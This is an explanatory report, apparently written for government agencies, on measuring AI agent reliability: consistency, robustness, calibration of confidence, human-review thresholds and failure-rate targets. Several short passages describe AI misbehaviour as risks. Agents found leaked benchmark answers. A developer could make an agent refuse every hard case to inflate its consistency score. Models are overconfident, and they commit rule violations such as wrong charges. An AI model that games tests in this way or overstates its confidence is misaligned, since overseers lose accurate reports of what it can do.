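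These errors had a large effect on accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8 percent on the original tasks and 71.8 percent on the cleaned set, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google. Removing the bad tasks didn't reliably improve consistency. This makes sense, because an agent that keeps giving the right answer to a question with a wrong answer key fails every time, and the formula counts that as perfect consistency. An agency that writes its own tests can make the same mistakes, and repeating the runs won't expose them.

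On GAIA, the software gave agents access to a folder that contained the answers, and many agents found copies of the benchmark online. The researchers closed these loopholes for the final version of the study.

The researchers planned to run each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, to remove deliberate randomness, but reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, don't offer that setting. They had GPT-4o reword each task five ways in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. They also changed field names, dates and other formats, and made 20 percent of tool calls fail. They asked each agent how confident it was and had a language model grade any rule violations.

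The fault test was milder than its 20 percent fault rate suggests. After each simulated fault, the test software retried the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5 percent, so only about 2 percent of calls ended in a lasting fault. Nine in ten of those were obvious errors, such as a timeout or a refused connection. The dangerous fault for an agent that counts late flights is a truncated reply, which it could easily mistake for a complete one. Truncated replies made up 5 percent of the lasting faults, or about one call in a thousand.

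Some of the rewordings also weren't equivalent to the original tasks. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A rewording mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital.

### What the study found

The table shows scores on the cleaned τ-bench for seven of the models. The scores come from the dashboard's pages for Google, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku.

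| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results (of 26) | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 10 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 59.0% | 0.73 | 8 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 6 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 | 0.84 |
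| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 1 − 0.17 = 0.83 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 | 0.92 |

The counts of mixed tasks are calculated from the scores. The paper specifies five runs per task, but the τ-bench figures on the dashboard fit three. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5 percent is 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) rounds to it. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9, so an average score of 0.83 means five tasks had mixed results.

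GPT-5.5 therefore completed 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time, and 23 or 24 at least once. If it had failed at random, about 13 tasks would have had mixed results instead of five. Like the steady agent's, most of its failures were on particular tasks, so an agency could look for a pattern in them. But the agency couldn't do this for the five tasks whose results changed between runs.

Consistency also has little to do with accuracy in this table. GPT-5.5 was almost four times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku but had only two fewer mixed tasks. Small differences mean little with so few tasks. For example, one task accounts for the whole gap in outcome consistency between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2.

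GPT-5.5 did worse on GAIA, where its accuracy was 62.8 percent and its outcome consistency 0.60, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. With five runs per task, a consistency of 0.60 means two runs of the same question would differ in outcome about a quarter of the time. The model's resource use typically varied by about half the mean on GAIA and about a sixth on τ-bench. GAIA is more open-ended, and its agents browse the live web, so some of this variation may come from changing search results rather than the model.

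Across the models, agents chose a similar mix of actions from run to run but varied the order much more. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.53 for consistency in their order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents need more stable planning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to do the same task.

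Agents handled technical faults better than reworded requests. Averaged over both benchmarks, 12 of the 15 models scored at least 0.95 for fault robustness, but only two did for prompt robustness. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive. The fault test was mild, which probably explains part of the gap. For several models, rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a research question may start a different search. Government work that resembles research, such as scanning cables for anything relevant, may be similarly sensitive to wording.

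The study's main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Its overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's confidence matches its results). Across the 15 models, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this difference comes from how reliability is scored, because even an agent that nearly always fails scores high on consistency and robustness.

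A fairer comparison is how much of the remaining shortfall each new model removed. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error rate on GAIA halved, but the shortfall in reliability fell by less than a fifth, from 0.22 to 0.18. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the error rate on τ-bench nearly halved, and the shortfall in reliability fell by about two-fifths, from 0.19 to 0.11. At least for these models, reliability clearly improved more slowly than accuracy on the open-ended tasks in GAIA, but only slightly more slowly on the structured tasks in τ-bench.

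Two benchmarks can't represent all government work, and the researchers used only one scaffold for each, though they acknowledge that another could produce quite different results. Suppliers have also released newer models since. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on the company's private tasks, including when it repeated them. Toloka, which sells AI training and testing data, matched the visible settings but ran the two models at different times, so it can't rule out changes on the supplier's servers. If the result is right, an agency that upgrades to a newer model may get a less consistent agent.

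### Whether better models make these measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agency could reasonably ignore consistency and wait for more accurate models only if those models reached perfect accuracy, because an agent that completes every task is also perfectly consistent. They note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a test of models on the successor to τ-bench, recorded a top accuracy of 80.0 percent on its airline tasks in November 2026. OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to many model suppliers, and it designed the test to compare those suppliers, not to find the most capable model.

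The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because the more accurate an agent is, the less inconsistent it can be. If an agent's accuracy is a, the chance that two runs of the same task differ in outcome is at most 2a(1 − a), which is 32 percent at 80 percent accuracy but only 2 percent at 99 percent. An agency would therefore learn much less from measuring the consistency of a 99 percent accurate agent than of an 80 percent accurate one.

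Even if an agent is 99 percent accurate, a department that handles many cases can learn something by running the same task twice. In a million claims a year, the agent would make 10,000 errors, and staff could find them far more easily if they followed a pattern. That accuracy figure also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. An agent might be right about 99 percent of neatly written requests and still fail often when people make typos or a database's date format changes. Robustness therefore needs its own test, however capable the model is.

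### When variation is useful

People sometimes want an agent's behavior to vary. Someone asking for ideas doesn't want the same list every time, and an agent that always follows one route may get stuck when that route is blocked. Training can also depend on variation, since a model has to try different strategies to discover better ones. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and say users can weight the measures differently or leave out those that conflict with their goals.

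In government work, how much weight each measure should get depends on the task. A planner who wants options for moving cargo may welcome different routes on each run. A claimant is entitled to the same decision as anyone else in the same circumstances, although the order in which the agent looked up the records may not matter. An agent that switches to a second database when the first one fails loses points for trajectory consistency, even though fault robustness requires the switch.

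Flexible weights also make it easier for a supplier to make a poor agent look good. The supplier could leave out any measure on which the agent scores badly, or raise outcome consistency by making the agent refuse every difficult case. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can game the metrics. An agency can limit this by choosing its measures, weights and minimum accuracy before it sees any supplier's scores.

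## Predictability: knowing which tasks will fail

An office can use an agent that makes mistakes if staff can predict which cases it will get wrong and handle those themselves. Three things can make this possible. The first is calibration, which means that the agent's confidence matches its success rate, so it completes 80 percent of the tasks for which it reports 80 percent confidence. The second is discrimination, which means that its confidence is higher on the tasks it completes than on those it fails. The third is predicting failures from the type of task, without using the agent's confidence. For example, staff may learn that an agent mishandles claims with foreign income.

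### Scoring an agent's confidence

Testers measure calibration by sorting tasks into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. They compare the average confidence c̄ in each bin with the success rate ȳ, and weight each gap by the bin's share of all tasks. The result is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

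The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared gap between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Suppose three agents each decide the same 1,000 benefit claims and get 100 wrong. The flat agent reports 90 percent confidence on every claim. The sorting agent reports 97.5 percent confidence on 800 claims, of which 20 are wrong, and 60 percent on the other 200, of which 80 are wrong. The overconfident agent has the same two groups but reports 99 percent confidence on the 800 and 90 percent on the 200.

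| | Flat agent | Sorting agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.086 |
| Errors left after people check 200 claims | about 80 | 20 | 20 |

The flat agent is perfectly calibrated and useless for triage. Staff with time to check 200 claims can only pick them at random, so they find about 20 errors and leave 80 among the other 800 claims. With either of the other agents, they check the 200 least confident claims and leave only 20 errors. (This assumes that the checkers catch every error they see, which real reviewers don't.)

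Staff can also correct the overconfident agent's calibration without changing the model. Past results show that the claims it rates at 90 percent are right 60 percent of the time, so a line of code can replace one number with the other. Rescaling can't help the flat agent, because its confidence contains no information about which claims are wrong.

An agent can get a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) by always reporting its average success rate, but this gives it a worse expected Brier score if it has better estimates for individual tasks. If the agent reports confidence c and its true chance of success is p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when c equals p. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses this property to train agents to report their confidence accurately.

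The Brier score can mislead testers who compare agents of different accuracy, because a more accurate agent can score better without being any better at picking out its failures. A flat agent that is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent scores 0.24, while the flat agent in the table scores 0.09. Rabanser and colleagues measure overall predictability as 1 minus the Brier score, which gives these two agents 0.76 and 0.91.

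### When to send a case to a person

Let r be the cost of having a person check a case and L the cost of an uncorrected error. If the agent is well calibrated, letting a case through has an expected cost of (1 − c)L. The office should pay for a check whenever that is more than r, which means whenever

c < 1 − r/L

If a check costs $15 and an error costs $300, the threshold is 95 percent. The sorting agent's 200 doubtful claims fall below it. Checking them costs $3,000 and the 20 remaining errors cost $6,000, for a total of $9,000. The flat agent's claims all fall below the threshold, so the office has to check all 1,000, which costs $15,000.

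The sorting agent saves money only if an error costs between $37.50 and $600. Below that range, even the doubtful claims aren't worth checking, and above it, even the confident claims need a check because one in 40 of them is wrong. Moderate discrimination therefore helps little with the most severe errors. An agency that faces such errors needs an agent whose confident group contains almost no errors.

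The threshold for human review should depend on how severe an error would be. If a mistaken payment of $2 million would be lost entirely, a 0.1 percent chance of error has an expected cost of $2,000, so a person should check that payment even if the agent reports 99.9 percent confidence.

Thresholds like these depend on calibration. Suppose an error costs $100, which puts the threshold at 85 percent. The overconfident agent reports 90 percent confidence in its doubtful claims, so all 200 go through unchecked. Their 80 errors cost $8,000, while checking the claims would have cost $3,000. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical software team that blocks code changes whenever an agent is more than 85 percent confident that it has found a bug. The team later finds that warnings with 90 percent confidence are right only 55 percent of the time, and that it has held up dozens of sound changes.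 An office with a fixed number of reviewers can avoid this problem by checking the cases with the lowest confidence, because it then needs only the ranking of cases by confidence.

An agent can also apply the threshold itself and abstain, declining to decide a case and handing it to a person. Pan and colleagues count justified abstention as a success. But an agent that abstains from every case makes no errors, so an error rate means little without the coverage, the share of cases the agent decides. If the sorting agent abstains below 95 percent confidence, its error rate falls from 10 to 2.5 percent and its coverage from 100 to 80 percent. Testers can repeat this calculation at every threshold and plot the results as a risk-coverage curve, which shows how many more cases the office must handle for each reduction in errors.

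An agent has to decide whether to abstain before it takes any step that can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to report their confidence after finishing a task. That is early enough to hold back a draft decision, but too late to stop a payment the agent has already sent.

### How well agents predict their own failures

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and that Anthropic's Claude models did especially well. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks in τ-bench but not on the open-ended questions in GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models than in their predecessors. The researchers think developers may have trained their models for calibration, though they can't confirm it. Rising accuracy may be a simpler explanation for part of the improvement in calibration, because a model that always reports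 90 percent confidence becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises towards 90 percent, even if nobody trains its confidence.

Faulty tests distort these results, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent. But only 26 tasks remained, and an accurate agent fails so few of them that they give little evidence of how well its confidence separates failures from successes.

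Other researchers have found severe overconfidence in coding. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports a test in which models estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. The models weren't allowed to reason at length first, because they might have solved the task while estimating. All of them overestimated their success, and the more capable GPT and Llama models did not tend to make smaller errors in their estimates.

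In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 harder tasks that involved changing several files. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each finished change and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
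| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates cut its expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Its discrimination stayed barely above chance because rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates. An agency would be badly misled if it accepted a supplier's calibration score as proof that this model can predict which tasks it will fail.

For all three models, estimates made before any work began distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after reviewing the change, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change raises the reviewing agent's confidence and draws its attention away from the difficulty of the task. When they told the reviewer to look for bugs, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, but fell slightly for GPT. With only 100 tasks,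 none of these differences is statistically significant. Asking several models didn't help much either. In 87 percent of cases, all three agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13 percent of those unanimous forecasts were right.

Training can make a model better at predicting whether it will succeed. Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks, which it attempted several times each. At every step the model reported its confidence that the attempt would succeed, and training rewarded it for a good Brier score against the final outcome. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its discrimination in the first few steps improved by 0.05 to 0.10, without loss in task success.

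The model mostly learned which tasks were hard, and was much less able to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task. Such training would therefore help with an agent that always fails on the same claims, but much less with one that fails at random. In a related experiment on recorded runs, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted success about as well as the trained confidence, or better, in two of three environments. An agent that is still working after many steps has often gone wrong, and a simple step counter can detect that.

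### Warning signs during a run

A warning halfway through a task would be more useful than one at the end, since staff could stop the agent before it wasted money or did damage. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such warnings in five models that searched the web to answer difficult questions. The models reported their confidence at every step, and the researchers also calculated several measures from the probabilities of the words the models produced.

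None of these signals had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 nine-tenths of the way through. At the last step, the models' stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. Li and colleagues attribute this late jump to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, agents abandoned their line of search an average of 8.5 times per run, so confidence at the halfway point often referred to a search unrelated to the final answer.

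An alarm that went off whenever confidence was below 80 percent at the halfway point would have been right 68 percent of the time. Because 62 percent of all runs failed, an alarm that went off at random would have been right almost as often. At the end of the run, the same alarm would have been right 95 percent of the time but would have caught only 46 percent of the failures. Raising the threshold to 90 percent would have caught 76 percent of the failures, and 88 percent of the alarms would have been right.

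Li and colleagues recommend letting a research agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. In their tests, this gave more accurate answers than making the agent stop and reconsider during the run, and took a similar number of steps. Restarting is safe for an agent that only reads web pages, but an agent that changes records would need to undo its first attempt before making a second.

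Early warnings may work better for agents that do change things. In a test of command-line work, where agents create and alter files, three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. Agents changed direction less often in this test, perhaps because their earlier changes limited what they could do next. But Kaddour and colleagues found almost no useful signal during their coding tasks. Confidence usually fell during a run, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

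The two studies' results also differ for finished work, where Li and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 on the command-line tasks. Some of the difference is probably because the command-line agents could run their programs and see the results, whereas the reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues could only read the code. If so, an office would get more useful confidence estimates by giving the agent a way to test its work, such as a second database where it can look up the same figure.

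### Forecasting from the kind of task

Staff can predict an agent's failures without asking it if they record which kinds of task it fails. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how unevenly coding agents perform in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October 2026, agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

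If an office had equal numbers of these two tasks and predicted success from the type alone, its forecasts would have an AUROC of 0.77, higher than that of any coding agent in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. These forecasts are also easy to act on, since ordinary code can send every task of the type that fails more often to a person.

A task's length is less informative. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. For an equal mix of the two groups, predicting success from length alone gives an AUROC of only 0.56.

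Human intuition is a poor substitute for such records. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that models perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. The paper calls this unevenness jaggedness and argues that developers should measure it. A manager who gives an agent the easy cases and keeps the hard ones for experienced staff may be giving the agent some cases it will fail and withholding others it could handle well.

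Records have limits too. After 30 tasks of one type, an observed success rate of 79 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Rates can also change quickly. In March, OpenAI's agents had completed only 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone. A government office's success rate would rise for the same reason if it began to send agents only the work they did well. A type of task that has never come up before has no record, so a person should handle it until there is one.

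### Predictable failures and rarer ones

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system that fails in foreseeable ways is better than one that fails less often but without any pattern. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by the same group, makes the weaker claim that this is "often" true. The weaker claim is right, as a comparison of the consequences shows.

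Suppose a predictable agent gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and all 50 are among the 100 claims with foreign income. An unpredictable agent gets only 10 wrong, but nothing distinguishes those claims from the rest. Each check costs $15, as before. The office can remove all of the predictable agent's errors by checking the 100 foreign-income claims, for $1,500. The unpredictable agent's errors cost the office 10L if it checks nothing, and removing them all requires checking all 1,000 claims, for $15,000.

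| Cost of one error | Predictable agent | Unpredictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1,500 | $500 |
| $300 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| $3,000 | $1,500 | $15,000 (checking every claim) |

The predictable agent is the better choice only if an error costs more than $150. Below that, the office would spend more on checks than it saved. (If an error cost $50, the office could also leave the predictable agent unchecked, but its 50 errors would then cost $2,500.)

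The comparison also assumes that the office can identify every claim that might go wrong. Even a fairly good warning sign may not make up for a large difference in accuracy. If the sign caught only 76 percent of the predictable agent's errors, 12 would get through, more than the other agent makes in total. The predictable agent would then be worse however serious an error was, unless the office checked every claim from both.

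Predicting failures also doesn't help if nobody can act on the prediction. An agent that reads embassy cables may reliably miss many of them in the first week of a war. Its operators could know this years in advance and still have nobody free to read the cables instead. They would be better off with an agent that missed fewer cables, even if they couldn't predict which ones it would miss.

Outsiders can also learn the pattern in an agent's errors. If an agent always approves a certain kind of false claim, a fraudster who finds out can submit the same claim repeatedly. Random errors are harder to exploit. Predictability protects an agency only if its staff find the pattern first and send those claims to a person.

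## How reliable is reliable enough

No agent is perfectly reliable, so an agency has to decide how many failures it can accept and then find out whether an agent stays within that limit. Engineers in dangerous industries set stricter limits for failures that do more harm.

### Targets set by consequence

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function is a protective task, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each level limits the chance that a function fails when needed, if it acts only occasionally, or its dangerous failures per hour, if it works continuously.

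| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous work |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

(Rabanser and colleagues give the limit for SIL 4 as less than 1 in 100,000, which is the strict end of its range.)

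Engineers start from the acceptable rate of harm and calculate how reliable a safety device must be. Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the operator will accept one explosion in 20,000 years. A safety valve may then fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies, which requires safety integrity level (SIL) 3.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. European guidance on certifying airliners explains that regulators derived this strict target from the record of existing aircraft. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one accident from system faults in 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could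 be catastrophic, and allowed each of them one in a billion hours.

An agency can set its own targets in a similar way. If it handles N tasks a year and can accept F failures of a certain kind, the highest acceptable failure rate is F/N. An office that decides a million claims a year might accept wrongly stopping benefits in 100 of them, or one in 10,000. If it would accept only one leak of its whole database per century, the limit is one leak per 100 million claims.

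### Counting in nines

Engineers often express such targets in "nines". Three nines means 99.9 percent and five nines means 99.999 percent, so each extra nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. The 1.1 million sessions that Pentagon staff ran on GenAI.mil in the first weeks it offered agents would have included about 1,100 failures at three nines and 11 at five nines.

The number of nines means little without a unit. A website with three nines of uptime (99.9%) is down for almost nine hours a year. An agent that succeeds on five nines of its tasks (99.999%) fails about once every four days if it attempts 1,000 tasks an hour.

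### Long tasks

A task with many steps needs much higher reliability at each step. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing k steps is

R = r^k

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 50-step task about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To complete 99.9 percent of such tasks, it would need to get 99.998 percent of steps right.

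This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step of every task. In practice, some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose an agent makes no errors on 90 percent of its tasks and errs on 10 percent of the steps in the rest. It still gets 99 percent of steps right on average, but it completes about 90 percent of its tasks instead of 61 percent.

The formula also leaves out recovery. An agent that gets an error message from a database can correct its search and continue. If it catches and repairs a share d of its errors before they do harm, then

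R = (1 − (1 − r)(1 − d))^k

With r at 99 percent and d at 90 percent, the agent completes 95 percent of 50-step tasks. But it can't recover from an error in a step that takes effect immediately and can't be undone. If one of the 50 steps is an irreversible payment that the agent gets wrong 1 percent of the time, checking afterwards can't raise its success rate above 99 percent.

### Time horizons

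METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how an agent's success rate depends on the length of a task. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50 percent. The agent usually works several times faster than the professionals.

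tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These two numbers make it possible to check the compounding formula. If GPT-5 had the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, a 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes. The measured one was little more than half that, so GPT-5 failed more short tasks than the formula predicts.

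METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Differences in difficulty probably explain this, because an agent that made errors at random would have had mixed results on nearly all of the tasks.

In May 2026, METR added the newest model on that page, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which has a 50 percent horizon of more than 16 hours. According to The Decoder, METR gives no precise figure because only five of its 228 tasks are that long. Horizons at 80 percent success are much shorter, at a little over an hour for the best models on general release in spring 2026. Suppliers have released stronger models since, and in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment,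 Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The 80 percent figures are also rough. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves could double them for recent models, and could cut the 50 percent figures by up to 35 percent. The choice of curve matters even more at higher success rates. Extending METR's type of curve through GPT-5's 50 and 80 percent figures gives a 99 percent horizon of about 30 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate per minute gives about two minutes. METR publishes neither estimate. METR (2026) says that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. If 2 percent were faulty, no model could exceed 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

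Results on real work look worse. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. For 1 September, Naam puts the best model's 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's report roughly supports this, since a METR-style curve through its success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks reaches 80 percent at about 16 minutes.

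However, Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from a broader index of benchmark scores rather than taking it from a METR measurement. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the gap with OpenAI shrinks to a factor of 33. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, which would shorten the 80 percent horizon a great deal. If 15 percent were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Even so, the gap is large enough that an agency shouldn't assume an agent will handle 16-hour tasks in its own offices just because it handled them in METR's tests. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, and few government tasks are.

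### What it takes to prove a target

Suppose an agent's true failure rate is p. The chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the highest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. This rule slightly overstates the limit when n is small. For eleven trials it gives 27 percent, while the exact figure is 24 percent. The last column below applies the rule to Transportation Command's summary, which runs once each morning.

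| Target | Failures per million tasks | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 300 | 10 months |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years |
| 99.99% | 100 | 30,000 | 82 years |
| 99.999% | 10 | 300,000 | 820 years |

Testers can run many trials at once, so time matters less than finding enough realistic cases and checking every result. If n trials show no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. If the checkers notice only half of the failures, that limit doubles to 6/n. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show 99.9 percent reliability from 3,000 to about 4,700.

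An agent also has to be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 3,000 tasks is three times as reliable as the target requires, but it would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 37 percent of the time. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would pass 74 percent of the time.

Agencies can easily misuse the rule. Running 300 tasks ten times each doesn't count as 3,000 trials, because repeating a task that the agent always completes successfully adds almost no new evidence. Restarting the test after each failure is another mistake. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck. If its developers change a few words of the instructions after each failed test without improving the agent, it has a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten tests.

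Testers can reduce the number of trials by concentrating on dangerous conditions, which Pan and colleagues call accelerated testing. Suppose severe failures can happen only when cables arrive in wartime volumes, and 1 percent of the agent's work is done under those conditions. Three hundred clean trials under those conditions would show that the severe failure rate there is at most 1 percent, so the overall rate is at most 1 percent of 1 percent, or one in 10,000. Random sampling would take 30,000 trials to show the same thing. Accelerated testing works only if testers are right about where severe failures occur.

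Aviation engineers can't show by testing alone that they have met their target either, since that would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Instead, they combine reliability figures for individual parts with an analysis of how those parts can fail together. For software, they rely on a strict development process. According to Princeton University's response to NIST, the aviation standard DO-178C requires deterministic behaviour, and IEC 61508 requires more rigorous development when the consequences of failure are more serious. Such methods work poorly for a language model because nobody wrote the rules it follows, so claims about an agent's own behaviour depend mostly on trials.

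### Rare, severe failures

Rabanser and colleagues graded the worst rule violation in each run as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the risk, where risk is the chance of a violation times the average severity of violations.

An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1 percent of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4 percent of runs. The first may have deleted a database, while the second may only have skipped a courtesy. They score the same because the scale weights the most severe violations only four times as heavily as the mildest, although real harms differ by much more.

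The researchers leave the safety score out of their overall reliability average and treat any decline in safety as violating a separate hard constraint. They do this because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent. If safety were one of four equal parts of the average, a fall in its score from 1 to 0.99 would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, which a slight improvement in handling typos could cancel out.

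On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and high-severity violations were rare. But the cleaned benchmark has only 26 tasks. Even if an agent ran each task five times without a severe violation, and every run counted as an independent trial, its true rate of severe violations could be as high as 2.3 percent. At that rate, a benefits office that handles a million claims a year would have 23,000 severe violations.

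An agency can't run enough claims through the agent to show that a leak will happen less than once in 100 million claims. It has to make the leak impossible, or make the agent only one of several things that would have to fail for a leak to happen.

### Why a second agent adds less than expected

The usual way to make a system more reliable is to add a check. If an agent gets 5 percent of claims wrong, and a second agent independently misses 5 percent of the errors it reviews, only 0.25 percent of claims should end up wrong. But two copies of the same model don't fail independently. If the model misreads a certain kind of foreign tax form, both copies will.

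*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents failed together over 18,000 tasks in which one handed its work to the other. Fixed software scored the results, so no AI grader could introduce errors. When both agents used the same small model, Mistral Small 24B, both failed 90 percent of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

If each agent fails at the same rate q, the chance b that both fail satisfies

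b = 0.9 × (2q − b), so b ≈ 0.95q

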